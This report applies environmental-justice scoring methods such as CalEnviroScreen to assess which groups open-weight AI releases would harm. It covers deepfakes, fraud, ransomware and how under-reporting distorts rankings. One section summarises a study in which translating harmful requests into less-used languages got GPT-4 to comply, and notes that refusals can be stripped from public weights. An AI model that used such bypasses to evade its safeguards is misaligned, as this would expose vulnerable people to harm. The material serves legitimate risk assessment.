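A closer equivalent to the circle would start with the people and organisations an attacker can reach. For sexual deepfakes, the exposed population might be everyone with enough photographs online to train a model. For ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, it might be organisations whose software has a known flaw that has not been fixed. These limits would be partly arbitrary, like the radius of a circle, and being within reach would not prove that an attack had occurred, but they would at least describe potential victims rather than customers.

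### Sexual deepfakes

The evidence that links open weights most directly to a particular group concerns deepfakes, which are realistic artificial images of real people. To make them reliably, people often modify an open-weight image model so that it generates images of one person. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires little computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. As few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer can be enough.

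Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted these modified models on public websites. On Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, they found 34,439 that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with a total of 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. They then labelled by hand 15,349 versions of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face, using each version's name and description. Of the 2,083 meant to depict an identifiable person, 2,008 (96%) depicted women. Not all of the women were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

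Every one of these models is a modified version of published weights, so the link with open weights is much firmer than for any other harm considered here. But the study counted models, not images or victims. One download may produce no pictures or thousands, and several models may depict the same woman. Not every deepfake is sexual, either. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the Celebrity models "sexy", and far fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave creators a reason to avoid explicit labels, so the true share of explicit models is probably higher. The study also left out models that people shared privately.

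The figures also give some evidence about marginal risk. Uploads of Celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Deepfake models made up 29% of the Flux versions in the sample, compared with 7% for Stable Diffusion. The release therefore seems to have made deepfakes easier or better. Some of the creators would have used Stable Diffusion if Flux had not existed, so not all of the increase is marginal. The data are also two years old, and there is no comparable count for newer image models.

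### Fraud and blackmail

For fraud, the best breakdown by group is by age. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The table below also shows sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate pictures of the victim.

| Age | All complaints | All losses | Sextortion complaints | Sextortion losses |
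|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | 11,316 | $1.3 million |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | 22,061 | $7.3 million |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | 11,855 | $8.1 million |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | 7,791 | $6.5 million |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | 5,139 | $6.2 million |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | 6,121 | $14.9 million |

People aged 60 and over filed the most complaints, but they are also by far the largest age group. The United States has roughly 80 million people aged 60 and over and 45 million in their twenties, and adjusted for population, both groups filed about 250 complaints per 100,000 people. People in their forties filed nearly 400. Losses per person still differed widely, at almost $100 for people aged 60 and over and about $13 for people in their twenties. Older people therefore lost far more per complaint, perhaps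 because they have more savings to take.

Sextortion shows the opposite problem with measuring harm by money. Victims in their twenties filed the most complaints, while people aged 60 and over lost the most money. An assessor who ranked the groups by financial loss would put under-20s last because they have little money to lose, even though sextortion accounted for more than a third of their complaints. The main harm to them is fear and humiliation, which dollar losses leave out.

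The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. The trade site PPC Land reports that people aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these and lost $352 million. They account for 14% of the AI-related complaints but 39% of the losses.

The label depends on the victim noticing that AI was involved. Victims of investment fraud connected only $632 million of their $8.6 billion in losses with AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press analysis of the figures. A victim is even less likely to know which model the criminal used, or whether it was open-weight or hosted, so the share of these losses that comes from open weights is unknown. The figures help set a baseline by showing how much each age group already loses, but they cannot show what a release would add.

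### Weakly defended organisations

Evidence on organisations is thinner still. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32 million. The average of about $9,000 per complaint is misleadingly low because the figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work, and some victims report no loss at all. The ten most common types of ransomware hit manufacturing, healthcare and government facilities hardest.

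A breakdown by sector does not separate a small clinic from a large hospital chain. To test whether poorly resourced organisations suffer more, an assessor would need to know each victim's size and security spending, and how many similar organisations escaped harm. The complaints also do not identify the model, if the attackers used one.

Capability tests give some indirect evidence of who is exposed. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on a well-guarded bank. They are a better guide to what an attacker might manage against a clinic with no security staff, but they don't measure how often attackers target such clinics.

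### Less-used languages

A model's safeguards can be weaker in languages that appear less in its training data. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 complied in at least one of the less-used languages, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is an old model and was never open-weight, so these rates are weak evidence about current releases.

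The experiment also measured refusals, which limit what an attacker can do. An English-speaking criminal can use a machine translator to exploit weak refusals in Zulu and then attack people who speak no Zulu. Once the weights are public, he can remove the refusals in every language. The risk to speakers of less-used languages depends more on how well the model writes their language and whether their banks, phone companies and police can recognise fraud in that language.

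Some criminals select victims by language. In November 2025 the FBI warned of people posing as US health insurers and Chinese police to defraud Chinese speakers in the United States. But the FBI's annual report breaks down complaints by age, state and country, not by language, so there are no national complaint figures for people like those in group C, the group at highest risk in the example.

### How under-reporting changes the order

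CyberScoop, a computer security news site, points out that the FBI's figures include only reported incidents and that an unknown number of victims never come forward. If every group reported the same share of its losses, the totals would be too low, but the groups would still be in the right order.

There are good reasons to expect different shares. The FBI says shame, fear and confusion often keep sextortion victims from seeking help. Some people do not yet know they are victims. SecureWorld reports that in 2025 the bureau contacted 3,780 people it had identified as targets of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% were unaware of the fraud. Agents were looking for frauds still in progress, so that percentage will not hold for fraud in general.

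Differences in reporting can reverse a ranking of groups, because the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of victims who report. In the invented example, the baseline is 300 losses per 100,000 people in group B and 400 in group C. If half of the victims in B report and a fifth of those in C do, the official figures will be 150 and 80, and C will appear safer than B. The order reverses whenever B's reporting share is more than one and a third times C's. Multiplying both figures by the same national correction does not fix the order.

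Uneven reporting is less likely to hide a large marginal effect. Under option 1, the rate rises by 40 in B and by 200 in C, but the reports would show increases of 20 and 40. The order is still correct, although the fivefold difference has shrunk to a twofold one. The order would reverse only if B's victims reported more than five times as often as C's.

Releasing model weights may also change how many victims report harm from AI. As fakes become more convincing, fewer victims will recognise them, so recorded harm could fall while actual harm rises. People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints in 2025 but only 14% of those labelled as AI-related. It is unclear from the figures whether criminals use AI less often against older people or older victims are less likely to notice it.

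About 219,000 of the FBI's complaints do not give an age, which adds to the uncertainty. That is more than any single age bracket contains. If they came mainly from people in their forties, that group would have the most complaints.

Victim surveys and bank refund records can reduce these problems. Where such data don't exist, it is better to set a plausible range for each group's reporting share and check whether the order of the groups changes within those ranges. If it does, the evidence doesn't support a ranking. Measures from earlier in the chain don't depend on victims coming forward. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, could count a model of a woman even if she had never heard of it.

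### Tracking modified versions

The count of deepfake models took a lot of manual work because nobody keeps a full record of how open-weight models change after release. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose one, though for a different purpose. Their voluntary scheme, Data and Impact Accounting, would attach a short record to each version of an open model, listing the hardware, training time, estimated water use, carbon intensity of the electricity and the earlier models it came from. Platforms could add download counts, and public dashboards would show the totals for each family of models.

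The argument resembles the one for cumulative-impact assessment, since each modification uses little energy but all of them together may use a lot. The paper's main example is weaker than it looks. The paper assumes that each of 146 documented versions of Meta's Llama 3 took between 1 and 500 hours of processor time, and concludes that together they used between half and three times as much as the original training, which took 7.7 million hours. But 146 versions at 500 hours each come to 73,000 hours, less than 1% of the original. Reaching even half would take about 7,700 versions at 500 hours each. The conclusion therefore depends on thousands of undocumented versions, which may well exist but which nobody has counted.

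The proposed record has no field for misuse or victims. The lineage and download counts would still help assess harm by showing which published models people choose for deepfakes and how quickly they switch to a new one. Hawkins and colleagues had to find the Stable Diffusion and Flux versions by searching model names, which misses versions with less informative names.

Adding a field for misuse would not be enough. Developers who report electricity use have little to hide, but someone who publishes a tool for sexual deepfakes has a strong reason to leave the field blank. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that creators already disguise the purpose of their models to stay within the platforms' rules. Information about misuse would have to come from victims, platforms and independent researchers, who could attach it to the lineage record.

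### EJScreen and the danger of a single data holder

Even a good public record can disappear, as EJScreen did. The EPA began developing this free online map of pollution and population across the United States in 2010. For each census block group, an area smaller than a tract, it gave figures for fine soot, ozone, diesel fumes, lead paint, and proximity to traffic and hazardous sites, among other environmental measures. It showed these alongside data on income, race, language, age and health, and combined each environmental measure with population data in an index. Residents, researchers and officials could use the same figures to see which areas needed a closer look.

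On 5 February 2025 the EPA removed EJScreen from its website as part of the Trump administration's retreat from environmental programmes. The public could no longer use the map or download the data from the agency. Outside groups then rebuilt much of the tool and put it online alongside other discontinued federal tools.

Volunteers could rebuild EJScreen because it drew on publicly available data, but they cannot replace the national census survey or a network of air monitors. If the government stops collecting that data, the rebuilt map will still work, but its figures will become less and less accurate. The rebuilt map also lacks the agency's authority, which may matter to a community that wants to use the results in a permit dispute.

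Data on harm from models are at least as vulnerable. The FBI holds the main US complaint records, banks hold the refund records, and a few platforms hold the download counts. Hawkins and colleagues were able to do their study because Civitai and Hugging Face let outsiders query their databases. If a platform closes that access, researchers can no longer count downloads. Deleting the deepfake models would be better for the women they depict, but the evidence may be lost too, and copies that people have already downloaded would still work.

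Keeping copies in several places is the obvious protection, but it is harder to do safely with victims' records than with pollution data. A copied list of women depicted in sexual deepfakes, or of people who have already fallen for a fraud, would help the next attacker. Universities, regulators and victims' organisations could hold the published totals and the definitions behind them, while at least two independent bodies kept the individual records under strict controls.

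## Combining burdens into a score, and testing the score

Even with good measurements, an assessor may find that one group suffers the most fraud, another the most sexual deepfakes and a third the most ransomware. A composite indicator combines such measures into a single score, so that officials can rank groups or set a cut-off. California has combined its pollution measures this way since 2013. The state uses the score to direct large sums of public money, so critics have examined the method closely.

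### How CalEnviroScreen calculates a score

August, Bangia and colleagues (2026) set out the calculation in the *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report*. The 23 indicators fall into four components. Exposures and environmental effects make up the pollution half of the score, and sensitive populations and socioeconomic factors make up the population half. The last column gives the results for the agency's example, a census tract in Parlier, southeast of Fresno.

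| Component | Indicators | Parlier tract: average percentile |
|---|---|---:|
| Exposures | 8, including ozone, fine soot, pesticides, drinking-water contaminants and traffic | 64.57 |
| Environmental effects | 6, including cleanup sites, hazardous waste and polluted waters | 40.96 |
| Sensitive populations | 4: asthma, cardiovascular disease, diabetes and low birth weight | 88.54 |
| Socioeconomic factors | 5: education, housing costs, limited English, poverty and unemployment | 81.27 |

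For each indicator, the agency sorts the tracts by raw value and gives each a percentile, the percentage of tracts with lower values. The Parlier tract's pesticide use, about 3,050 pounds per square mile, puts it at the 95th percentile. The agency then averages the percentiles within each component. Environmental effects get half the weight of exposures because they show that pollutants are present in an area but don't show that people come into contact with them.

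Pollution burden = (exposures + 0.5 × environmental effects) ÷ 1.5

Population characteristics = (sensitive populations + socioeconomic factors) ÷ 2

For the Parlier tract, these figures are 56.70 and 84.91. The agency divides each by the highest in the state (82.39 and 96.71) and multiplies by 10, so each half of the score has a maximum of 10. It then multiplies the two halves to get the final score.

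Score = 6.88 × 8.78 = 60.41

The highest possible score is 100, and 60.41 puts the tract in the top 5% of the state.

Averaging within components gives the indicators unequal weights that are easy to overlook. Asthma is one of four indicators in its component and makes up an eighth of the population half of the score, while ozone is one of eight in its component and makes up a twelfth of the pollution half. Adding an indicator also reduces the weight of the others in its component. When version 5.0 of the tool added diabetes, low birth weight went from a third of its component to a quarter.

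The score also has to distinguish missing data from zeros. A tract with no hazardous-waste site gets a zero for that indicator. If the data are missing, the tract gets no value, and the average uses the remaining indicators. A tract with two indicators at 80 and a third blank averages 80 if the blank counts as missing data, but 53 if it counts as zero.

### Why the agency ranks and multiplies

The indicators come in different units, from pounds of pesticide to percentages of households, so the agency has to convert them to a common scale. August and colleagues chose percentiles, which are easy to explain and require no assumptions about how the raw values are distributed. The researchers were also more confident in the order of the tracts than in the exact distances between them. They wanted a high score to reflect many burdens at once, and a method sensitive to a few extreme values would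 undermine that.

They multiply the two halves of the score because pollution tends to do more damage to people who are already vulnerable. In one study they cite, the association between long-term exposure to fine particles and cardiovascular disease was 50% stronger for women in poorer neighbourhoods. Some people, such as children, may be ten times more sensitive than others to certain chemicals. Emergency planners also multiply, calculating risk as threat times vulnerability.

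This evidence supports giving vulnerability some weight, but it does not establish how much. If two tracts have the same pollution score but population scores of 4 and 8, the second gets twice the total, whereas the study of women found a difference of 50%. The reasons for ranking and multiplying also conflict. August and colleagues explain that a tract at the 30th percentile is not necessarily three times as affected as one at the 10th, yet multiplication treats such ratios as meaningful. Pollution probably also helps to cause asthma and heart disease, which the score treats as vulnerabilities, so it may count some pollution twice.

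For harm from models, multiplication is better justified when both numbers are real rates. For example, the number of fraudulent calls times the share that succeed gives the number of losses. But an assessor who starts from losses should not multiply again by how easily a group is deceived, because the loss rate already reflects that. A vulnerability weight should cover only what the loss rate leaves out, such as how hard victims find it to recover.

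### What ranks leave out

A percentile doesn't reflect the size of the gap between one tract and the next. If pesticide use in the Parlier tract rose tenfold, its percentile on that indicator would rise by less than five points. Because that indicator is averaged with the others, the tract's total score would rise from 60.4 to no more than 60.8.

Percentile scores lose the most information at the top of the scale. *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2023) measured the gaps between percentiles in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the values spread. For the median indicator, the 60th and 80th percentiles were 0.6 standard deviations apart, and the 80th and 99th were 2.6 apart. In a percentile score, these gaps are almost equal, at 20 and 19 points.

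The agency has a reason to accept this drawback, because a faulty extreme reading cannot dominate a score made from ranks. The drawback matters more for a model release, which may add one severe harm to one group. In the invented fraud example, group A has the lowest rate of serious losses and group C the highest, both in the baseline and under all three options. The ranks would therefore be the same in all four cases, even though publishing the full weights raises group C's rate from 400 to 600.

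### When the rule decides the order

Suppose one tract scores 9 for pollution and 4 for population characteristics, and another scores 6.2 for both. If the agency added the two scores, the first tract would rank higher, by 13 to 12.4, but multiplying them ranks the second higher, by 38.4 to 36.

Huynh and colleagues found a real case of this. A tract with scores of 9.2 and 4.3 missed the cut-off for state funding, while one with 6.5 and 6.1 qualified. Their products are 39.56 and 39.65, so the second tract scored higher by only 0.09. If the scores had been added instead, the first tract would have scored higher, by 13.5 to 12.6.

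Multiplication favours places where both halves are fairly high over places where one is extreme. Whether that is right depends on how much severe pollution should count when residents are healthier or better off, which no formula can settle. A score for model harms would involve the same judgement. Journalists who suffer constant harassment but have support from employers and lawyers might score 9 for harm and 4 for vulnerability, and multiplication would rank them below a group that scores fairly high on both.

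### An audit of the score

Huynh and colleagues tested how much such choices matter statewide. They rebuilt version 4.0 of the tool, the version before the current one, from its published method, and their copy designated exactly the same tracts as the original. Designated tracts are those in the top 25%, which California calls disadvantaged communities.

The team then replaced percentiles with standard deviations, averaged the two halves instead of multiplying them, and added health measures such as cancer and chronic kidney disease. Two options for each of these three choices give eight possible versions, the official one and seven alternatives.

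| Change from the official version | Tracts whose designation changes |
|---|---:|
| Average the halves instead of multiplying | 1.4% |
| Add the health measures | 4.3% |
| Use standard deviations instead of percentiles | 5.4% |
| All three changes together | 9.8% |
| At least one of the seven alternatives | 16.1% |

The last row gives the widely quoted figure of 16%, which counts every tract that would gain or lose its designation under any of the alternatives. No single alternative changed more than 9.8%, though even that is a lot when only a quarter of tracts are designated. The choice between adding and multiplying can reverse the order of two tracts, but it mattered least overall.

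The uncertainty was greatest near the cut-off, where a tract's position could vary by 44 percentile ranks between versions, compared with 18 at the 95th percentile. The tool is therefore better at identifying the most burdened tracts than at separating tracts at the 74th percentile from those at the 76th.

The researchers estimated how designation affects funding by comparing tracts just above the cut-off with tracts just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. These tracts are nearly alike in other respects, so a jump in funding at the cut-off is probably the effect of designation. Using version 3.0 scores and state climate spending from 2017 to 2021, they estimated that designation raised a tract's funding by 104%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 145%.

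The researchers put the total at $2.08 billion over four years. This figure is less certain than the percentage because it applies an effect measured at the cut-off to all 2,007 designated tracts. Some spending records also named only a legislative district, so they had to decide which tracts within it received the money. Other methods and subsets of the data still gave large effects, mostly between about 80% and 170%.

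The team also had a computer search for the weights and methods that would most help or hurt one political party. The number of designated tracts in that party's districts could rise by 39% or fall by 34%. Somebody with control of the method could therefore manipulate it, though this result isn't evidence that anybody has. August and colleagues accept that the tool is sensitive to how the agency combines the data and which indicators it uses. They argue that public input and an open, reproducible method help prevent misuse.

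Even well-meant changes to the score leave some communities worse off. Adding more health measures would reduce the influence of low birth weight, which disproportionately affects Black infants, so some tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation. Emergency-room visits for asthma, one of the official indicators, understate illness among people who seldom use emergency rooms. When the researchers used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with many foreign-born residents qualified. Fraud complaints have the same weakness as emergency-room visits, because they depend on who seeks help as well as who suffers harm.

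*Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, an audit published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2024, proposes as one remedy designating any tract that qualifies under at least one of several versions. California had already done something similar by keeping tracts that qualified under version 3.0, which reduced sensitivity by about 41%. Tiered funding would also soften the cut-off. The audit's percentages apply to the older versions, although version 5.0 still uses percentiles and multiplication.

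### The 2026 dispute over San Francisco

Small changes near a cut-off can decide whether a tract qualifies. The six tracts in Chinatown and the Tenderloin that qualified in the January draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0 did not qualify in the final version in July. Eddie Ahn, who runs Brightline Defense, told CalMatters that the result showed the "total failure of environmental science" in California.

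Amy Gilson, a spokesperson for OEHHA, replied that the scores rank tracts against each other and do not measure burdens in absolute terms. She said the data corrections had caused "very minor changes" to indicator scores for some Bay Area tracts and had only slightly affected the region's share of the top 25%. This may well be true, but the changes still matter to residents of a tract that was just inside the cut-off and is now just outside it.

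Huynh argued in the same article that combining the indicators introduces subjectivity, which might explain the low rankings of dense Bay Area neighbourhoods. He also pointed to indoor air quality, for which San Francisco has data but the state does not. The tool omits this burden because OEHHA accepts only indicators with statewide data. However, his audit tested an earlier version of the tool and cannot explain why these six tracts moved.

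Large changes between draft and final versions have happened before, and they have also helped the Bay Area. *CalEnviroScreen Comparison Analysis*, by the region's planning bodies (MTC/ABAG), notes that the number of qualifying Bay Area tracts rose from 56 in the draft of version 3.0 to 105 in the final version.

Residents also objected to changes since version 4.0. The City and County of San Francisco (2026) complained that one Bayview tract had dropped from the top quarter to below the 30th percentile in the draft. OEHHA found that 183 tracts, about 2% of those in the state, rose or fell by more than 30 percentile points between versions 4.0 and 5.0. Of these, 38 had been in the top quarter, and the agency attributed most of their declines to new tract boundaries. It added a warning to the online map for tracts with sharp changes, advising users to look at local evidence as well.

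Because the scores are relative, a tract's rank can fall without its air getting any cleaner if conditions elsewhere get worse or the agency redraws a boundary. Inside Climate News' *State Vulnerability Metric Overlooks San Francisco Neighborhoods* describes a resident named Jackson who has mice and mould in her home. Her tract was about to lose its status, although she said conditions in the neighbourhood had not improved.

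Designation can depend on more than the score. CalEPA, the state environmental agency that includes OEHHA, has "broad discretion" over the criteria (CalEPA 2026). Its preliminary proposal covered tracts that scored in the top 25%, tracts in the top 5% for pollution alone, tribal lands and some tracts that had qualified under the previous version. Brightline wanted it to include the top 35%, along with tracts within half a mile of a qualifying one. Gilson said the agency was trying to be inclusive without diluting the investments. Four city departments, led by the San Francisco Environment Department, also objected in *Proposed Amendments to CalEPA's 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation*, a letter of 14 August.

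California can correct a mistake in the next version of the tool, which OEHHA plans to start work on in 2027. A developer that published weights because a group scored just below a cut-off could not correct that decision later.

### Scores before and after a release

August and colleagues warn against using CalEnviroScreen to assess a proposed action, and they also rule out using it for forecasts or before-and-after comparisons. A release decision requires such a comparison because the assessor has to estimate how much harm publication would add.

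Scoring can go wrong even without percentiles, as the invented example shows. Suppose an assessor scales the fraud rates so that the worst-affected group always scores 10, much as California scales each half of its score.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline rate per 100,000 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Baseline score | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Rate if the developer publishes the full weights | 110 | 340 | 600 |
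| Score if the developer publishes the full weights | 1.8 | 5.7 | 10 |

Every group suffers more fraud after the release, but no group's score rises. Group C stays at 10, and the scores for A and B fall because the assessor now compares their fraud rates with a much higher rate in group C.

The assessor could avoid this by keeping the baseline scale. With 400 losses fixed at a score of 10, group B would rise to 8.5 and group C to 15. But the score would then add little to the rates, which are easier to understand. A composite score is more useful earlier in the assessment, for finding groups that already bear several burdens and need a closer look. The assessor then needs to estimate the added harm separately, in losses or victims per 100,000 people.

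### Advice from the National Academies

The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) gives the most detailed advice on building such scores. The National Academies, private bodies that advise the US government on science, wrote it after the White House's environmental council asked for help with a national tool. That tool classified communities as disadvantaged or not, so it could not distinguish a place with one burden from a place with ten. The report recommends a cumulative score instead.

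The committee's conditions were that developers should define what they want to measure before choosing indicators, record the reasons for every major choice, and check the results with people who live in the places concerned. Developers should also measure the effects of racism or, if they cannot, include race, which California leaves out. The committee also warned about hidden weights. In the national tool, categories with more indicators had more influence because they gave a community more chances to qualify.

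The committee also called for an uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the results vary when the developers change their choices, and a sensitivity analysis, which shows which choices cause the variation. Developers can change one choice at a time, or they can change many at once with a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the score thousands of times with randomly drawn settings. Changing one at a time is simpler but can miss effects that appear only when two choices change together.

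Huynh told CalMatters that composite indicators are exploratory tools and that people should not base decisions on them. The committee was less strict and was willing to let agencies designate communities by score, provided they test and document the score. The committee's position is easier to defend for grants, which an agency can redistribute later, than for releasing model weights, which nobody can reverse.

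A second committee, with 16 members, examined cumulative-impact assessment more broadly at the EPA's request. It published its report on 9 October 2025, according to the University of Kansas' *New report presented to EPA evaluates future of 'cumulative impact assessment'*. On 14 November the EPA told the National Academies to stop all work on the project, so the pre-publication version became the final one.

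Ellickson (2026), in *We (Still) Have the Science on Cumulative Impacts*, summarises the advice for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that supports such assessments. By her account, the committee recommended combining measurements with people's experiences, and counting the resources that protect a community as well as the stressors that harm it. One example concerned tribal members, some living in urban areas and others in rural ones.

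This is closer to the problem of released weights than a map of census tracts is, because the victims of a fraud may also be scattered across a country. Counting resources would matter too, because a fraud helpline in a group's own language lowers its vulnerability, and an assessment limited to stressors would miss that. August and colleagues conclude from recent guidance, including this report, that an assessment has to fit the stressors and the decision in question, and that no single tool works for all of them.

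### A score for harm from models

An assessor could adapt California's method to build a score from the harms people already suffer and how hard it is for them to recover. The table adds two invented indicators to the fraud rates in the running example.

| | Group A: under 60 | Group B: 60 and over | Group C: limited command of the main language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious fraud losses per 100,000 a year | 100 | 300 | 400 |
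| Victims of sexual deepfakes per 100,000 a year | 80 | 10 | No data |
| Fraud victims who cannot earn the money back | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The first two rows make up the harm half of the score, and the third makes up the vulnerability half. Group B does worst on the third row because many of its members have retired. Nobody has counted deepfake victims in group C, because the records in this example give age but not language.

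A reader who saw only a single score could not question the decisions behind it. Equal weights would treat the highest deepfake rate as equivalent to the highest fraud rate, although the harm from deepfakes is mainly humiliation and the harm from fraud is mainly financial. The third row concerns recovery from fraud, so an assessor who multiplied the whole harm half by it would be assuming that people who cannot replace lost money also find it harder to recover from a deepfake, which may be false. The assessor would also have left out ransomware and harassment, counted victims rather than measured the severity of each case, and chosen how to handle the blank cell.

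### Testing the score

The National Academies' advice can be turned into a short procedure for model harms.

1. Before calculating anything, list the choices and at least one reasonable alternative for each. This makes it harder to pick a method for its result.
2. Calculate the score for every combination of weights, scaling and missing-data rules. If there are too many combinations, draw a large random sample.
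3. Report how often the order of the groups changes, and how often a group crosses any cut-off.
4. Identify which choices cause the changes.
5. Where the order is unstable, publish the separate indicators instead of the score, with any gaps marked.

For the invented table, an assessor might test four choices with two options each, which makes 16 versions of the score. The assessor could give deepfakes the same weight as fraud or half as much, and could express each rate as a share of the highest rate or use only the groups' ranks. The assessor could also multiply the two halves or add them, and count the blank cell as zero or leave it out of the average.

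In the versions that use equal weights, shares of the highest rate and multiplication, Group B scores 7.5 for fraud and 1.25 for deepfakes, an average of 4.375. Multiplying that by its vulnerability score of 10 gives a total of about 44. Group C scores 10 for fraud and 6.25 for vulnerability, but its deepfake score is blank. If the blank counts as zero, C's harm average is 5 and its total is about 31, which puts it behind B. If the blank is left out, C's harm average is 10 and its total is about 63, well ahead of B.

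Group A comes last in all 16 versions. B comes first in eight and C in the other eight, and the missing-data rule alone determines which. The weights, the scale and the choice between adding and multiplying never change the order. (For ranks, this calculation gives the highest of three groups 10, the middle one 6.7 and the lowest 3.3, or 10 and 5 where only two groups have data.)

An assessor who ran this test would learn that it is better to find out how common sexual deepfakes are in group C than to argue about how to weight the burdens. Even a rough estimate might be enough. In the version worked through above, C overtakes B if its rate is more than 32 per 100,000. If nobody can establish whether the rate is above that level before the decision, the assessor should publish the table with its blank cell and leave the order of B and C open.

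The result does not mean that each group has a 50% chance of being worse off, because the versions are not equally plausible. Counting a blank as zero, in particular, is hard to defend when nobody has looked for victims. That rule would also suit a developer who wanted to publish the full weights, because it makes the group most exposed to that release look less burdened. Fixing the rule in advance, or letting an outside panel choose it, would remove the temptation to pick it for that reason.

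A stable order can still be wrong, because every version uses the same data. The test should therefore also vary each group's reporting share within its plausible range.

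## Finding harm that an average conceals

The simplest way to summarise the added harm estimated for each group is to take an average. In the fraud example, serious losses average 165 per 100,000 adults a year if the developer does not release the model. Publishing either the full weights (option 1) or the version that is stronger in the main language (option 2) raises the average to 192. Both options add 27,000 cases a year across the country, a rise of 16%, but the groups fare very differently under the two options.

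| | Group A: under 60 | Group B: 60 and over | Group C: limited command of the main language | Whole country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rise under option 1 (full weights) | 10% | 13% | 50% | 16% |
| Rise under option 2 (weaker in other languages) | 16% | 17% | 14% | 16% |
| Rise under option 3 (hosted access) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Added cases under option 1 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 27,000 |
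| Added cases under option 2 | 11,200 | 13,000 | 2,800 | 27,000 |
| Added cases under option 3 | 3,500 | 3,750 | 1,000 | 8,250 |

Someone who saw only the last column could not tell options 1 and 2 apart. Group C has 5% of the adults but suffers 37% of the added cases under option 1 and 10% under option 2.

Smaller groups affect the average less. If group C had 50,000 members instead of 5 million, an increase of 200 per 100,000 would add only 100 cases to a national total of about 165,000. A total of that size varies by several hundred from year to year by chance alone, so nobody watching the national figure would notice that fraud against the group had risen by half.

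### A falling average and a fixed ranking

An average can also improve for decades while the same people remain the worst off. Fine-particle pollution, made up of specks small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood, fell by about 70% in the United States between 1981 and 2016. Colmer, Hardman and colleagues (2020) tracked the decline in *Disparities in PM2.5 air pollution in the United States*, using satellite data, ground monitors and models of how pollution travels. They found that an area's pollution rank in 1981 very strongly predicted its rank in 2016.

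*Air pollution down in the U.S. but still hurts marginalized communities most* (Colmer and Shimshack, 2020) reports that average pollution fell from 34 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre in the most polluted tenth of census tracts, and from 13 to 4 in the cleanest tenth. The gap shrank from 22 micrograms to 6 (the figures are rounded), but the dirtiest tracts still had about two and a half times as much pollution as the cleanest.

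Whether this counts as progress on inequality depends on the measure. Colmer and Shimshack emphasise the ranking because they think fairness depends on who is better or worse off at a given time. But lungs respond to the amount of pollution in the air, and residents of the dirtiest tracts now breathe 24 micrograms less of it, whatever happened elsewhere. Both points are sound, so it makes sense to report both the difference and the ratio. *Measuring Environmental Inequality* (2016) compared several measures of unequal exposure to air pollution, found that they ranked places differently, and concluded that no single indicator covers every concern about fairness.

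The average gap in fine-particle exposure between Black and white Americans fell from about 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 2000 to 0.5 in 2015. *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?* (Currie, Voorheis and Walker, 2023) attributes more than 60% of the narrowing since 2000 to the Clean Air Act. A new national limit on fine particles forced cuts in the most polluted areas, where Black residents made up a larger share of the population. Differences in income, education and household structure explained almost none of the gap, and people moving house explained little of the change. Exposure fell by a similar percentage for both groups.

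*The Changing Nature of Pollution, Income, and Environmental Inequality* (Colmer, Qin and colleagues, 2024) traces the pollution gap between the median Black household and the median white household back to 1984. The gap fell by 66%, from 2.48 micrograms to 0.84. Nearly all of that fall (1.61 of the 1.64 micrograms) came from shrinking differences between the levels of the pollution ranking, and very little from Black households moving down the ranking. In both 1984 and 2015, the median Black household breathed dirtier air than 72% of white households. At the dirty end of the distribution, however, changes in rank accounted for 47% of the narrowing between 2005 and 2015.

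Option 3 in the fraud example raises every group's rate by 5%, so the order of the groups and the ratios between them stay the same. But the difference between groups A and C widens from 300 to 315 losses per 100,000. An assessor who measured only ratios would report that hosted access had no effect on inequality.

### Group rates and individual risks

A group's rate is itself an average. Under option 1, group C has 600 serious losses per 100,000 people, but each member does not necessarily have a 0.6% chance of a loss. Suppose criminals trade lists of people who have paid a fraudster before, and a tenth of group C is on them. If those people have a rate of 4,200 and everyone else in the group has a rate of 200, the average is 600, although nobody's risk is close to it. The people on the lists have about a 1 in 24 chance of a loss each year and suffer 70% of the group's losses. Inferring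 individual risks from group figures is called the ecological fallacy.

The fallacy causes larger errors when people within a group differ more. Currie and colleagues could check this for air pollution because they had individual census responses linked to small areas. In 2000 the national gap in exposure between Black and white Americans was about 1.5 micrograms, while the average gap between Black and white residents of the same tract was only 0.012, so tract averages hid almost none of the difference. No comparable data exist for fraud, where two people on the same street may have very different risks.

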